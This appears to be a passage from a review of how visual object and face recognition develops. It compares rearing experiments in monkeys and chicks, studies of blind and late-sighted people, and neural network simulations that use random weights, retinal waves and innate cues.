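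In *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017) studied the cortex. They hand-reared three rhesus macaques for about a year, wearing welders' masks to hide their own faces. The monkeys had toys, moving fur-covered surrogates and several play sessions a day, and could hear and smell other monkeys behind a curtain. Four control monkeys lived with other monkeys. The deprived monkeys did see some faces during experiments, but the experiments took at most two hours a week and included faces for only a small part of that time. They first saw pictures containing faces after 90 days, and their first scans with faces took place between 151 and 225 days.

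In the scanner, the monkeys saw 20-second blocks of faces, hands or objects. By 200 days the controls had four or five patches that responded more to faces than to objects. The deprived monkeys had weak, inconsistent patches or none. To check whether the weak responses were real, the team compared the pattern of face responses across repeated scans, leaving out points that responded selectively to objects. The correlation between scans was 0.72 in the controls and 0.02 in the deprived monkeys, so the deprived monkeys' apparent face responses were mostly noise.

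The rest of the deprived monkeys' visual cortex looked normal. The monkeys had patches for hands, bodies and scenes in roughly the usual places, and their hand patches were slightly larger than the controls'. Their map of the visual field correlated at 0.82 with the controls' map. General neglect or poor vision would not produce such a selective loss. The part of the cortex where face patches normally form still responded to faces, though less than to hands or objects.

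Arcaro and colleagues also recorded where the monkeys looked in 19 photographs with both faces and hands. All four controls looked more at the faces, and all three deprived monkeys looked more at the hands. With seven animals, a perfect split in this direction would happen by chance one time in 35. The controls favoured faces well before they had detectable face patches, so something other than the patches must first draw a monkey's eyes to a face.

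| | Sugita | Arcaro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Monkeys raised without faces | 10 Japanese macaques | 3 rhesus macaques |
| Length of deprivation | 6 to 24 months | about a year |
| Test of preference | faces against objects | faces against hands |
| Result | preferred faces | preferred hands |
| Other results | told individual faces apart | no normal face patches, but hand, body and scene patches |

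### How far the two studies conflict

Most of the apparent conflict disappears when behaviour and cortex are considered separately. A monkey can tell two faces apart without a brain region dedicated to faces, by using the same features that distinguish other objects. Similarly, *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network* (2021) reports that face-selective units developed in a network trained without faces. A preference for looking at faces may not need the cortex if a subcortical detector directs newborns' attention, as the Conspec theory holds. Sugita's monkeys could therefore have had no face patches, and Arcaro's might have been able to tell faces apart, which the team did not test.

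The studies seem to conflict on preference for faces. Arcaro and colleagues conclude that looking at faces is learned, and they dispute Sugita's evidence. They say that the deprived monkeys in his 2008 study looked at faces more than objects only on average, and that neither this difference nor the monkeys' ability to discriminate faces was statistically significant, although both were in the controls. If so, Sugita's result is weaker than usually described. But a nonsignificant difference in a few animals does not show that they had no preference.

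Arcaro's test has a similar weakness, because it compared faces with hands. The monkeys saw the hands that brought their milk and toys, but a mask hid the caregiver's face. A monkey with a mild inherited interest in faces could easily come to find hands more interesting, and would then fail this test but pass Sugita's.

The deprived monkeys saw no photographs containing faces before they were 90 days old, so the study cannot show what they would have preferred in their first weeks. *Face processing in animal models* cites work on three-week-old rhesus macaques with no experience of faces, which supports a coarse early response to faces. An early preference that fades if the monkeys see no faces would fit both that work and Arcaro's results.

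Monkeys might be born with a face region that withers if they see no faces, just as a closed eye loses its influence on V1. Arcaro and colleagues reply that nobody has found a region selective for faces at birth, whereas a map of the visual field is already present then. They add that an innate face region that needs faces to survive is hard to tell apart from a learned one, which makes the idea almost impossible to refute. It could be refuted, though, if someone recorded from neurons in face-deprived monkeys at two or three weeks old, before much could have withered. Arcaro and colleagues' experiment shows that monkeys must see faces to have normal face patches, but not whether seeing faces builds the patches or preserves them.

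Experience can certainly build a brain region for something that evolution did not prepare the brain to recognize. *Inborn and experience-dependent models of categorical brain organization* describes monkeys that developed patches selective for letters and numbers after intensive training, but only if they trained when young. There seems to be a time limit for faces as well. Arcaro and Livingstone report that when the deprived monkeys later lived among faces, their face-selective regions never became as strong as those of other monkeys.

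### Chicks that have seen one object

A young monkey needs a caregiver, so it sees hands, cloth and movement whenever it is fed. Chicks can walk and feed themselves within a day of hatching. Wood and Wood (2015), in *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition*, explain that they can therefore hatch chicks in darkness and raise each one alone in a chamber that contains no solid objects and has screens for two opposite walls. Chicks also imprint on an object they see soon after hatching, becoming attached to it and trying to stay near it, so an experimenter can test recognition without training them.

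In an experiment published in 2013, Justin Wood raised 35 chicks this way. For a week each chick saw a single virtual object on one of the screens, turning back and forth through 60 degrees. In the second week one screen showed that object, usually from a new angle, and the other showed an unfamiliar one. A trial counted as correct if the chick spent more time near the familiar object. The chicks recognised their object from the original range of views and from 11 new ones. They succeeded even when the unfamiliar object was more similar, pixel by pixel, to what they had seen before than the new view of their own object was.

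Wood and Wood reduced the input further. Ten chicks saw only three still images of an object, which showed it from views 15 degrees apart and changed once a second. Each chick then had 189 trials over a week. The unfamiliar object always appeared from the front, which made it look as much like the imprinted one as possible. On new views the chicks were right 59% of the time, with a standard error of three percentage points, so they recognised the object, but not very well.

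Smooth motion appears to help newborn chicks a great deal in learning to recognise objects. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reviews experiments in which an object moved too fast or jumped between positions while the chick was learning it. After fast motion, the chick's memory of the object was distorted in the direction of movement. After jerky motion, chicks failed even simple tests of colour and shape. An animal that learns by linking images it sees in quick succession should make these mistakes. DiCarlo and colleagues suggested this learning rule for the primate ventral stream, and the chick experiments are some of the best evidence that an animal can have it when it first begins to see.

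*The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* reports that chicks raised with line drawings of an object performed at chance on object recognition, even after watching the drawings for more than 100 hours. Chicks evidently do not inherit a general ability to extract shape from whatever they see. Three-year-old children recognise line drawings shown for a fifth of a second, but they have spent years looking at solid objects.

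However, some of chicks' expectations about objects persist despite contrary experience. Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024), in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, tested whether chicks expect a hidden object to go on existing. According to the summary in *Woods’ new preprint on object permanence*, some chicks lived in a virtual world where they saw thousands of events that contradicted this expectation and none that supported it. They still behaved as if hidden objects persist. They could not have learned this from what they saw, so it is close to the kind of innate expectation that core knowledge proposes. But it concerns where an object is and does not help a chick tell one object from another.

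### Networks raised in the same chamber

The chick results seem to show a clear advantage for biological brains over networks that need a million photographs. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, tested this by giving networks images of the chicks' surroundings. They built a copy of the chamber in a video-game engine and moved a simulated chick around it, recording an image from its camera ten times a second. This produced 80,000 images for each of the four conditions in which the real chicks had lived.

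Most of their networks were vision transformers, which cut a picture into small squares and learn how much each square should draw on every other. A transformer doesn't have a convolutional network's local filters, so it has to learn more of the spatial structure of images for itself. The training used no labels. If zₜ is the network's output for the image at time t, and s measures how similar two outputs are, training minimised

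loss = −log { [exp(s(zₜ, zₜ₊₁)/τ) + exp(s(zₜ, zₜ₊₂)/τ)] / Σₖ≠ₜ exp(s(zₜ, zₖ)/τ) }

where τ is a constant, here 0.5. The loss falls when the network responds to the next two images much as it does to the present one, and differently to the other images in the batch. The three images cover about 300 milliseconds.

To test the networks, the team froze them and trained one added layer to tell the two objects apart. When this layer was trained on 11 of the 12 ranges of views, all the transformers matched or beat the chicks on the remaining range. They still matched the chicks when the layer was trained on only one range. Convolutional networks with the same training scored about seven points higher, perhaps because of their built-in filters.

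The added layer was trained with labels for both objects, but the chicks had none, so Pandey and colleagues devised a test without labels. They trained a decoder to reconstruct pictures of the imprinted object from the network's output, and counted a trial as correct if the decoder reconstructed that object better than the unfamiliar one. The transformer was correct on 62.1% of trials, clearly above the 50% expected by chance. This test is the fairer comparison with the chicks, and the network did much worse on it than on the test with labels.

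Whether the transformers were "data hungry" also depends on whether one counts the images in the dataset or the total number of times images were presented. Pandey and colleagues suggest treating every 100 milliseconds of a chick's visual experience as one image. By that measure, a chick that sleeps half the time sees about 430,000 images a day, or 3 million in its first week, nearly 40 times as many as the 80,000 in the network's dataset. But the network went through its dataset 100 times, which makes 8 million presentations, between two and three times the chick's total.

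The later paper, by Pandey, Lee and colleagues, separates the effects of architecture and training. It reports the percentage correct for convolutional networks of different depths, before and after training without labels.

| Network | Random weights | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, learning from successive images | 52.5 | 77.2 |
| 10 layers, learning from altered copies of each image | 60.1 | 88.9 |
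| 34 layers, learning from altered copies of each image | 76.1 | 80.3 |

The smallest network started near chance and learned nearly everything it needed, while the largest could do most of the task with random weights. Structure and experience can therefore substitute for each other, and we can't tell from a score at the end of training which one a learner relied on. The untrained networks' scores also suggest that this test is quite easy. It has only two objects, and a deep stack of random filters followed by one trained layer can often distinguish them.

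As another control, the team trained some networks on video from cameras worn by adults going about their lives, using the same number of images. These networks had never seen the imprinted object, yet they generally did about as well on the chick test as those trained in the chamber. This shows that the networks had mostly learned features useful for many objects. A chick must also remember its particular object, and in the networks, the added layer or the decoder did this.

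The pattern of errors is better evidence that the networks resemble the chicks. Some viewpoints were consistently hard for chicks. When the team split the birds into two groups at random, the groups' scores across the 12 viewpoints correlated at 0.84 after adjusting for group size. Nearly all the networks that learned from successive images agreed with the chicks' average about as well as a single chick did. With only 12 viewpoints, though, some of the agreement may come from the pictures themselves, since a view in which the two objects look alike is hard for any learner.

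Pandey and colleagues (2023) conclude that a generic learner, "with no hardcoded knowledge of objects or space", is sufficient for this kind of recognition. That description fits the transformer's initial weights, but the simulation also supplied an inductive bias, the rule that successive images belong together. The programmers also made the simulated chick turn its head as it walked to keep the object in the centre of its view, whereas a real chick looks at its object because it inherited a tendency to imprint. Of the four categories of innateness set out earlier, the experiment removes specific content and much of the architecture, but keeps a learning rule and a bias of attention.

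It is uncertain how much of this applies to primates. Wood and Wood argue that birds and mammals process sight with similar cells and circuits, although mammals arrange these in layers and birds in clusters. But a chick has to look after itself from the first day, so the selection pressure for vision that works from the start has been stronger in chicks than in infants that are carried. A chick is also recognising one individual object, whereas a child learns that cups of different shapes are all cups. The experiments show that an animal brain can become tolerant to changes of viewpoint without labels and with very little variety of experience, but not that a primate brain does so in the same way or as early.

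### Category regions in people who have never seen

Researchers can study the effects of a lifetime without sight in adults blind from birth. If category-selective regions develop through visual experience, as the results from face-deprived monkeys suggest, we would not expect the ventral cortex of blind people to be divided by category.

Van den Hurk, Van Baelen and Op de Beeck (2017), in *Development of visual category selectivity in ventral visual cortex*, scanned 14 people blind from birth and 20 sighted people while playing them sounds associated with faces (such as laughing and chewing), bodies, scenes or objects. The patterns of activity in the blind participants' ventral cortex distinguished the four categories. These patterns were similar enough to sighted people's responses to pictures that a program trained on them could identify which category a sighted person was seeing. The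 result held in a few participants born without eyes, in whom not even spontaneous retinal activity could have shaped the cortex.

In *Visual Experience is not Necessary for the Development of Face Selectivity*, Ratan Murty and colleagues (2020) presented faces by touch rather than sound. Sounds can make people think of a face without conveying its shape. According to Discover's *Face Selectivity in the Blind Brain*, 15 blind and 15 sighted people felt 3D-printed faces and other objects while in a brain scanner. The blind participants' brains responded selectively to faces in the lateral fusiform gyrus, where the fusiform face area lies in sighted people.

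The face regions found in people blind from birth are a problem for the theory that such regions form where they do because infants look straight at faces. Ratan Murty and colleagues propose that long-range connections determine the location. In their account, if a patch of cortex is wired from birth to areas that deal with voices, expressions and other people, signals relevant to those areas will drive the patch more often and strengthen its responses. A sighted child gets the richest of these signals from seeing faces, and a blind child gets them from touching faces and hearing the sounds they make. The genome would have to specify only the connections, not a picture of a face. Nancy Kanwisher, the study's senior author, is cautious about this suggestion, saying in Medical Xpress (2020) that the connections are "perhaps" playing a causal role.

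The blind participants had decades of non-visual experience of faces from touching their own and hearing other people's voices, so their face responses are not evidence of innate knowledge of faces. *Face shape processing via visual-to-auditory sensory substitution* shows how quickly such a response can appear. Blind adults already skilled with a device that turns images into sound spent about 12 hours learning to recognise cartoon faces through it. Afterwards, their fusiform gyrus responded more to the learned faces than to new, inverted or scrambled ones. The region was evidently ready to take up information about face shape, which the participants gained through practice.

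The monkey and human results can both be right on this account. A monkey raised without seeing faces would have the connections but lack the visual input they normally carry. Arcaro and colleagues tested only responses to pictures, and nobody knows whether the same patch would have responded when a deprived monkey felt a face or heard another monkey call. The normal position of the hand patches also makes sense if something other than competition with faces determines it. People may also have connections that macaques lack.

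*Categorical representation from sound and sight in the ventral occipito-temporal cortex* (2020) sets out an alternative to the connection-based explanation, in which early visual biases, such as one towards curved contours, guide where each category settles in cortex. It cites adults who played Pokémon intensively as children and have a distinct response to the characters in a consistent location. Inherited connections to social areas seem unlikely to explain that location. In *Factors determining where category-selective areas emerge in visual cortex*, Op de Beeck, Pillet and Ritchie combine the two views, proposing that a category settles where cortex already prefers some of its visual properties, lies at a suitable stage of processing, and has the right connections to the rest of the brain. The blindness studies show that the visual preferences are not essential, but they could still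 matter in sighted people.

Sight also seems to make the regions more distinct. In sighted people, faces and written words activate separate parts of the ventral cortex. *Visual experience contributes to separation of face and language responses* (2024) compared sighted and blind adults and concluded that vision helps separate these responses. Kanwisher likewise told MIT News that visual input probably plays a role in sighted people.

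### When sight comes late

Mattioni, Rezk and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of a transient neonatal visual deprivation*, scanned adults who were born with dense cataracts and had surgery in infancy. The analysis covered 14 people who had been effectively blind for 3 to 143 days after birth (median about 70 days) and 16 people with normal sight. All of them saw six pictures each of faces, bodies, houses, tools and words.

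The team compared each brain region's responses with two patterns, one based on simple visual features and the other on category. In V1, the cataract group's responses matched the simple features less closely than the controls' did. Further along the ventral stream, the team found no measurable difference in how well the two groups represented category. The cataract group still saw less sharply at the time of the scan, but this doesn't explain why only V1 was affected. When the team showed blurred pictures to people with normal sight, responses weakened in V1, and so did category responses in the later areas.

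Adult category responses thus do not require vision during the first two months, even though O'Doherty and colleagues found that infants' brains separate categories by that age. The responses could still be learned, because the participants had seen normally or nearly so for at least 18 years since their operations. Three of them had also been blind for ten days or less. The later areas did surprisingly well with impaired input from V1. Mattioni and colleagues found the same pattern in a network trained on altered images, so ordinary learning may be able to compensate for damage at an early stage.

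Project Prakash, founded by the neuroscientist Pawan Sinha, treats blind children in India, many of whom have been blind for years, and studies how they learn to see. In 2011 Richard Held and colleagues reported on five patients, aged 8 to 17, whom they had tested within two days of surgery. The children looked at or felt a simple solid shape and then had to pick it out from a pair. When choosing by sight, they were right 92% of the time if they had seen the shape first, but only 58% of the time, close to chance, if they had felt it. Some became much better at matching touch to sight within days.

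The 92% means that a brain without years of visual practice can tell simple shapes apart almost at once. Recognising things in ordinary pictures takes longer. In 2017, Tapan Gandhi and colleagues reported on five children who gained sight late in childhood. Straight after surgery, the children could not tell pictures of faces from pictures of other things, but they improved markedly over the following months. If people are born with a visual template for faces, it did not help these children when they first saw, although it may have deteriorated during years of blindness. The template cannot have been essential, since the children learned to tell faces from other things without it.

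Unlike infants, the people born blind who gained sight through surgery could already talk, knew by touch that a face has two eyes above a mouth, and could be told what they were looking at, so their progress does not show how much a child can learn without labels. Their eyesight also remained poor after surgery, which may explain some of their early failures. And they had missed the gradual change from blurred to sharp vision that may help infants learn to recognise faces.

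In 2009 Yuri Ostrovsky and colleagues at Project Prakash studied three people who had first received treatment at 7, 13 and 29. At first they saw overlapping shapes as a jumble of fragments, and took patches of different colour or brightness for separate objects. They did much better when the shapes moved, just as the four-month-olds saw one rod behind a block only if its ends moved together. About a year later they could separate many objects in still pictures too. Ostrovsky and colleagues suggested that motion had taught the three people which parts belong together, and that they could then group parts the same way in things that stood still.

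## Simulations that build in structure before training

Genes and spontaneous activity have already shaped an animal's brain by the time its eyes open, so a rearing experiment can control what the animal sees but not the brain it starts with. In a simulation, researchers can choose the starting structure too. They can give a network random weights and never train it, or let it learn from the kind of activity that occurs before birth. They can also start it with weights that resemble trained ones, or give it a simple cue about which parts of a video to learn from.

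### Face-selective units in random networks

AlexNet contains units that respond more strongly to faces than to other objects before any training. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) drew the network's weights at random from a bell-shaped distribution whose width depended only on the size of the previous layer. A genome would need almost no information to specify such weights. The team studied the 43,264 units of the last convolutional layer, which applies 256 filters at each of 13 by 13 positions.

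The team tested the network on 200 greyscale pictures from each of six categories (faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs), matched for brightness, contrast, size and position. A unit counted as face-selective if it responded significantly more to faces than to any non-face category, with p below 0.001. On average, 250 units in a network met this criterion, or about 0.6% of the layer. In the first layer only 0.008% did, so face selectivity seems to need several layers of filtering.

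To compare these units with neurons, the team used an index of how strongly each one prefers faces:

index = (mean response to faces − mean response to other images) / √[(σ²faces + σ²others) / 2]

where σ² is the variance of the responses in each group. The typical index of 465 units did not differ significantly from that of 158 face-selective neurons in monkey IT (p = 0.077), and Baek and colleagues call the two comparable. However, a second test in the same paper, which compares the whole spread of values, did find a difference (p = 0.0002). The units had some other properties of face neurons. They responded less to upside-down faces, and they kept their preference across moderate changes of size, position and rotation.

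The team also trained a simple classifier to tell faces from other things, using the network's responses to 40 pictures of each kind. On new pictures, the classifier did about as well with the 465 face units as with all 43,264 units in the layer, and much better than with 465 units that had no preference. But it did about as well with units that preferred hands, horns, flowers or chairs, so face detection did not depend on the face units. It also required labelled pictures to train the classifier.

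### What a preference for faces means in a random network

There are too many face units for all of them to be false positives. If no unit had any real preference, about 43 of the 43,264 would pass the test at this level by chance, and only half of those would favour faces. The units also preferred faces in new photographs from four other sets, so the preference is real. But it may have little to do with faces in particular. Any random filter responds more to some pictures than to others, and a layer with tens of thousands of units will contain some that respond most to whichever category looks most distinctive.

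The counts for other categories support this reading. In the sample with 465 face units, 772 units preferred horns, 107 flowers, 63 chairs and 7 hands, although nobody supposes that primates inherit a mechanism for detecting horns. Baek and colleagues tested the 1,000 categories of ImageNet and found selective units for only 39. Categories whose pictures produced tightly clustered responses in the network tended to have more of these units (r = 0.59). Baek and colleagues conclude that selectivity for faces may not be a special case.

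The result also depends on the pictures used to find the units. A unit that responds more to faces than to four kinds of object might respond even more to clocks. The new pictures were all of faces, so they could not be used to test this. Copies of the same filter at different positions also had different preferences, which suggests that a unit's preference depended partly on where the parts of these aligned pictures fell. However, the units responded much more to intact faces than to scrambled ones, so they were not simply detecting an eye or a patch of skin.

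Face patches appear in much the same places in different monkeys, which is especially hard to explain by random wiring. Baek and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that genes may determine where the brain keeps and refines the selectivity that random wiring produces.

After training on 500 ImageNet categories chosen to exclude recognisable faces, the networks' remaining face units had a weaker preference for faces. Adding faces as an extra labelled category made the preference stronger, though fewer units had it than before training. A weak initial preference could therefore fade in an animal that never sees faces, a possibility that Arcaro and colleagues' experiment on monkeys raised without faces left open. But the preference also weakened after training on ordinary ImageNet, which has faces in many of its pictures but no label for them. The control monkeys had no labels either, yet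 they developed normal face patches, so training with labels is a poor model of their development.

### Convolution without training

Individual units are easy to select from a large population, so a stricter test is whether a whole untrained network predicts brain responses. Atlas Kazemian, Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner of Johns Hopkins University ran this test in 2025 on convolutional networks, transformers, and fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from the whole previous layer. According to ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study*, they greatly increased the number of random features in the last layer and used weighted sums of them to predict responses in monkey V4 and IT and in human visual cortex.

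More features helped the convolutional networks far more than the other two architectures, which improved only a little. In some cases the convolutional networks rivalled a trained AlexNet at predicting monkey IT. In people, they came close to AlexNet's performance in early visual cortex and reached about 70% of it in higher areas of the ventral stream. The other two architectures remained much worse even with equally many features, so the number of features alone does not explain the convolutional networks' advantage.

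The team then removed the step that replaces negative values with zero. Predictions became much worse, and extra features no longer helped. Shuffling the pixels, so that each filter received scattered points instead of a continuous patch, also reduced performance. Both changes left the number of weights about the same. The benefit came from combining local filters with a nonlinear step, a combination the brain also has in some form.

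Although the best untrained network predicted neural responses well, a linear classifier trained on its features was far worse at categorising scenes than one trained on AlexNet's features. Local random features evidently preserve much of the information that drives visual neurons, but not in a form that lets a simple classifier identify the category. DiCarlo and colleagues regard transforming information into such a form as the ventral stream's main achievement.

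Bonner argues that if training on massive data were the crucial factor, changes to architecture alone could not produce brain-like systems. The result does show that training is not the only factor. But the trained AlexNet dates from 2012, and the weighted sums were fitted to brain data even though the network itself was untrained. The remaining gap in higher human areas may reflect meaning or feedback connections, as ScienceBlog suggests, or simply visual learning. Wang and Ponce (2025), in *Structure as an inductive bias for brain–model alignment*, more cautiously say that structure alone "can help to explain" the match.

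A better architecture can close more of the gap. *Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* (2025) reports a search that repeatedly altered convolutional architectures and kept those that best matched the brain. With random weights, the selected networks scored higher than networks trained to classify images, on both regression and representational similarity. The search resembles evolution on a small scale, except that it selected for similarity to brain data. It therefore shows that such architectures exist, but not whether selection for survival would find them.

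### Waves across the retina

An animal's visual system receives patterned input before the eyes open, because cells in the developing retina fire in bursts that spread to their neighbours. *On the Role of LGN/V1 Spontaneous Activity as an Innate Learning Pattern* (2021) reports that these retinal waves occur roughly once a minute and appear in most common vertebrates studied, including chicks, turtles, cats and rats. The visual pathway does not develop properly if experimenters abolish or alter the waves.

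Albert, Schnabel and Field (2008), in *Innate Visual Learning through Spontaneous Activity Patterns*, proposed that the waves serve as training images. They generated patterns on a grid of cells using a rule with three settings, p, r and t. A random fraction p of the cells is available to become active. A wave starts when all the available cells within a radius r of some point switch on. Any other available cell joins if at least t cells within distance r of it are active, and the wave grows until no more cells can join. For example, with p = 0.7, r = 3 and t = 8, 70% of cells are available, each needs at least eight active cells within three steps to join, and the wave forms an irregular blob.

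The team cut 10,000 small patches from such patterns and applied independent component analysis. This method multiplies each patch x by a table of weights W:

s = Wx

It chooses W to make the outputs in s as statistically independent of one another as possible. Each row of W is a filter. Earlier researchers had found that when the patches come from photographs of nature, the filters resemble the edge-detecting simple cells of V1. A Gabor function, which is a striped pattern that fades towards its edges, describes them well:

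g(u, v) = exp(−u²/2σᵤ² − v²/2σᵥ²) cos(2πfu + φ)

where u and v are positions across and along the stripes, σᵤ and σᵥ set the size of the pattern, f is the number of stripes per unit of distance, and φ shifts them sideways.

The artificial waves produced filters of the same kind, as did waves from a more realistic model of the retina. Every wave has a front, with active cells on one side and silent ones on the other, and a small piece of that front looks like an edge in a photograph. Control images of random noise with the same pairwise correlations between points as natural images produced no such filters, which confirmed that the edges mattered. The filters still appeared when the team removed most of the pairwise correlations from the waves and photographs, leaving images like line drawings.

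Albert and colleagues present this as proof only that spontaneous patterns could train V1. They chose the model's settings partly for mathematical convenience, and they note that chemical signals also guide growing nerve fibres. In ferrets, waves in the retina have largely ended by the time V1 becomes active, so activity in the thalamus may influence V1 more directly. The model also produces individual filters without arranging them into a map.

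Retinal waves also move, and a network can learn more from motion than from a still pattern. In *Slow Feature Analysis on Retinal Waves Leads to V1 Complex Cells*, Dähne, Wilbert and Wiskott (2014) looked for features whose values change slowly as a simulated wave passes. These features behaved like V1's complex cells. A unit's output changes slowly if it keeps responding while an edge moves a short distance, so selecting for slowness favours units that tolerate small shifts.

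### Training modern networks on waves

In *Unsupervised learning on spontaneous retinal activity leads to efficient neural representation geometry*, Ligeralde, Kuang and colleagues (2023) trained an 18-layer convolutional network on about 60,000 frames of spontaneous retinal waves recorded in young mice. The network was trained to respond similarly to consecutive frames and differently to frames from other waves. They then froze the network and trained one added layer on labelled photographs.

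The waves helped most with recognising which of ten pictures was shown after it had shifted position. They gave only a slight improvement over random weights in sorting photographs into ordinary categories. Shuffling the frames made the network worse than an untrained one at recognising shifted pictures. The network seems to have learned from the waves that a pattern remains the same when it moves, but the waves contain no information about what the members of a category, such as cats, have in common.

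In *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026) used transformers without convolutional layers, because convolution already builds in some tolerance to shifts. They simulated retinal waves with settings based on recordings from chicks and trained the networks on up to 160,000 images. The learning rule, which they also used in their chick simulations, groups successive images.

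Before training, the networks had no orderly response to the orientation of lines, and they grouped objects by colour rather than shape. After training, early layers responded similarly to lines of similar orientation, and later layers grouped objects more by shape. Units in later layers also drew on larger areas of the image than those in early layers, as in the ventral stream. None of these changes appeared when the team scrambled the order of the images, so they depended on the waves' smooth movement.

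Pandey and colleagues conclude that it is "unnecessary to postulate a central role for genes" in organising the visual system. This goes too far, because the researchers supplied the simulation's layers, its learning rule and a generator of realistic waves. In an animal, something has to produce all of these. The waves, for example, require retinal cells that excite their neighbours and must recover after firing. The result is still good evidence that genes need not specify each edge detector or the size of the area it covers.

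The comparison with newborns is also weaker for shape than for edges. The studies the paper cites for shape sensitivity were not of newborns, and O'Doherty and colleagues found that the lateral region that responds to whole objects in adults was still immature at two months. Retinal waves carry no information about colour, so training a network on them would do little to keep it grouping objects by colour.

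Retinal waves may also prepare an animal to see motion. TUM (2025), a release from the Technical University of Munich, describes networks that had to predict what a mouse would see next while running down a corridor. Networks first trained on retinal waves did best, both on this task and on lower-quality footage of more complex real movement, filmed from a cat's point of view.

### Learning that does not need sight

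If V1's edge detectors develop this way, they are innate in the sense that they do not depend on visual experience, but they are also learned, because connections change in response to patterns of activity, possibly by the same rule that operates after the eyes open. Albert and colleagues call this process "innate learning". *ReWaRD* (2023), which also trains networks on retinal waves, describes it as an inductive bias that comes from data.

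This reduces how much information a genome would have to hold. Albert's generator has only three settings, and the learning rule requires no extra genetic information if the animal needs it later anyway. It also means that an ability found in an animal that has never seen could still have been learned.

Retinal waves cannot explain everything that develops without sight, because the ventral cortex distinguishes categories even in people born without eyes. Spontaneous activity elsewhere in the brain might contribute to the layout of these category responses, but no wave simulation has yet produced a similar layout.

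### Better starting weights and fewer labels

A network can also start with some of the benefits of training already in its weights. In *Wiring Up Vision* (2022), Geiger, Schrimpf and colleagues asked how far they could cut labelled training while keeping a network's match to the primate ventral stream. They began with CORnet-S, a network with four stages that correspond to V1, V2, V4 and IT. They measured brain match by averaging five scores, one for predicting neural responses in each of these four macaque areas and one for predicting which objects primates confuse.

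Full training went through ImageNet 43 times, for a total of 55 million labelled updates. The team tried to reduce the training in three ways: using fewer images for less time, improving the random starting weights, and training only the output layer of each stage after V1 and the final classifier.

| Reduction | Share of the fully trained network's brain match |
|---|---|
| About 2% of the labelled updates | about 80% |
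| Better starting weights and no training | 54% |
| Training about 5% of the weights | nearly 80% |
| All three together | 79% |

The last version needed about 14 trillion changes to individual weights, compared with some 3,000 trillion for full training. However, the scores are shares of the fully trained network's score, which averaged only 0.42 on a scale where 1 is the best score that the noise in the data allows.

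The untrained network's overall score was 54%, but its scores varied widely between areas. It predicted V1 and V2 as well as the trained network did, though the trained network did not predict them especially well. It reached 75% of the trained network's score for V4, 39% for IT and only 6% for behaviour. A linear classifier trained on its last stage reached 5% of the trained network's accuracy on ImageNet. As in the Johns Hopkins study, networks needed little or no training to predict early visual areas but a great deal to recognise objects.

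After 100,000 labelled updates, a network with ordinary random weights reached half of the full brain match, slightly less than the improved starting weights achieved with no updates. With only 1,000 images shown once, combining the improved starting weights with selective training raised the score by up to 27 percentage points. With all the data, the combination lowered it by 17 points, presumably because most of the weights could no longer change.

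Even the reduced number of labels is high for a young primate. The team cites an estimate that a macaque's IT reaches an adult level within about 10 million waking seconds. A million labelled updates in that time would be one every ten seconds. Human infants hear usable names for things at most a third as often, and macaques don't hear them at all.

The team derived the better starting weights from a fully trained CORnet-S. They grouped its weights into clusters, recorded how common each cluster was, and drew new weights at random from this summary. For the first layer, they fitted Gabor functions to the trained filters and sampled new ones with similar properties. The "newborn" network therefore started from a summary of weights produced by 55 million labelled updates, so its 54% does not show what a brain could achieve without labels. The genomic-bottleneck simulations have the same limitation.

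The summary left out which connection had which weight, which probably explains why the network predicted early areas well but could not recognise much. Its first layer, at least, might not need labels, since Albert's waves yield Gabor-like filters without any. In a related version of the network, replacing the sampled Gabors with ordinary random weights lowered the untrained score by 13 percentage points. Nobody has shown that unlabelled activity before birth could supply the later layers' starting weights.

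The same sampled weights also helped in other architectures, though not equally. When Geiger and colleagues used selective training, the network ResNet-50 kept 91% of its brain match, while a more compact network kept 78%. A summary of good weights for one brain design might therefore be partly reusable in another.

### Learning to recognise hands from movement

An innate cue can be more specific than a good set of starting weights without containing a picture of what the animal will learn to recognise. Hands are hard to discover as a category without labels because they take many shapes and often occupy little of the scene. In *From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts*, Ullman, Harari and Dorfman (2012) gave a system a detector for "mover events", in which something moves into contact with a stationary thing and causes it to move or change.

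The detector divides a video into squares of 30 by 30 pixels and reports an event when four things happen in the same square:

1. The square is still for at least two seconds.
2. Motion enters it and leaves again within a second.
3. The square is then still for another two seconds.
4. It looks different from before.

A hand that takes a cup off a table meets these conditions, but a person who walks past does not, because the background looks the same afterwards. The detector only has to register local motion and compare the image before and after it, so it needs no concept of a hand or even of an object.

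The system treated the area around each event as a probable picture of a hand. To compare this cue with others, the team took 2,500 regions picked out by each cue and counted how many contained a hand.

| Cue | Regions that contained a hand |
|---|---|
| Visually striking regions | 0.5% |
| Regions likely to contain an object | 0.2% |
| Features typical of pictures of people | 1.8% |
| Any strong motion | 16.8% |
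| Mover events | 64.7% |

At first, 97% of the detections made by a standard classifier trained on the mover regions were correct, but it found only 2% of the hands in the test videos, mostly those grasping something. The system then followed each detected hand for up to two seconds, collecting pictures of it in other positions. It also learned where hands usually are in relation to the face, shoulders and arms. It could then use familiar arm positions to find hands that looked unfamiliar, and use familiar-looking hands to learn new arm positions. After three rounds, the system was nearly as good as one trained on hands that people had labelled in the same videos.

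A detector trained on video of people's own hands, filmed from near the head, was much worse than the mover-trained detector at finding other people's freely moving hands. When each found 2% of the hands, the share of detections that were correct was about 15% for the first and 97% for the second. The footage came from adults, and an infant's view of its own hands may be even less informative.

The system also used mover events to learn where people were looking. People usually look at an object as they reach for it, so the system paired a picture of the person's face at the start of each event with the direction from the face to the event. Given a new face, it found the ten most similar faces in its memory and averaged their directions, giving more weight to the closer matches. On people it had not seen before, it was almost as accurate as two adults who judged the same pictures. Infants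 begin to follow another person's gaze at around three to six months, and the model offers one way they could learn to do so without being told where anyone is looking.

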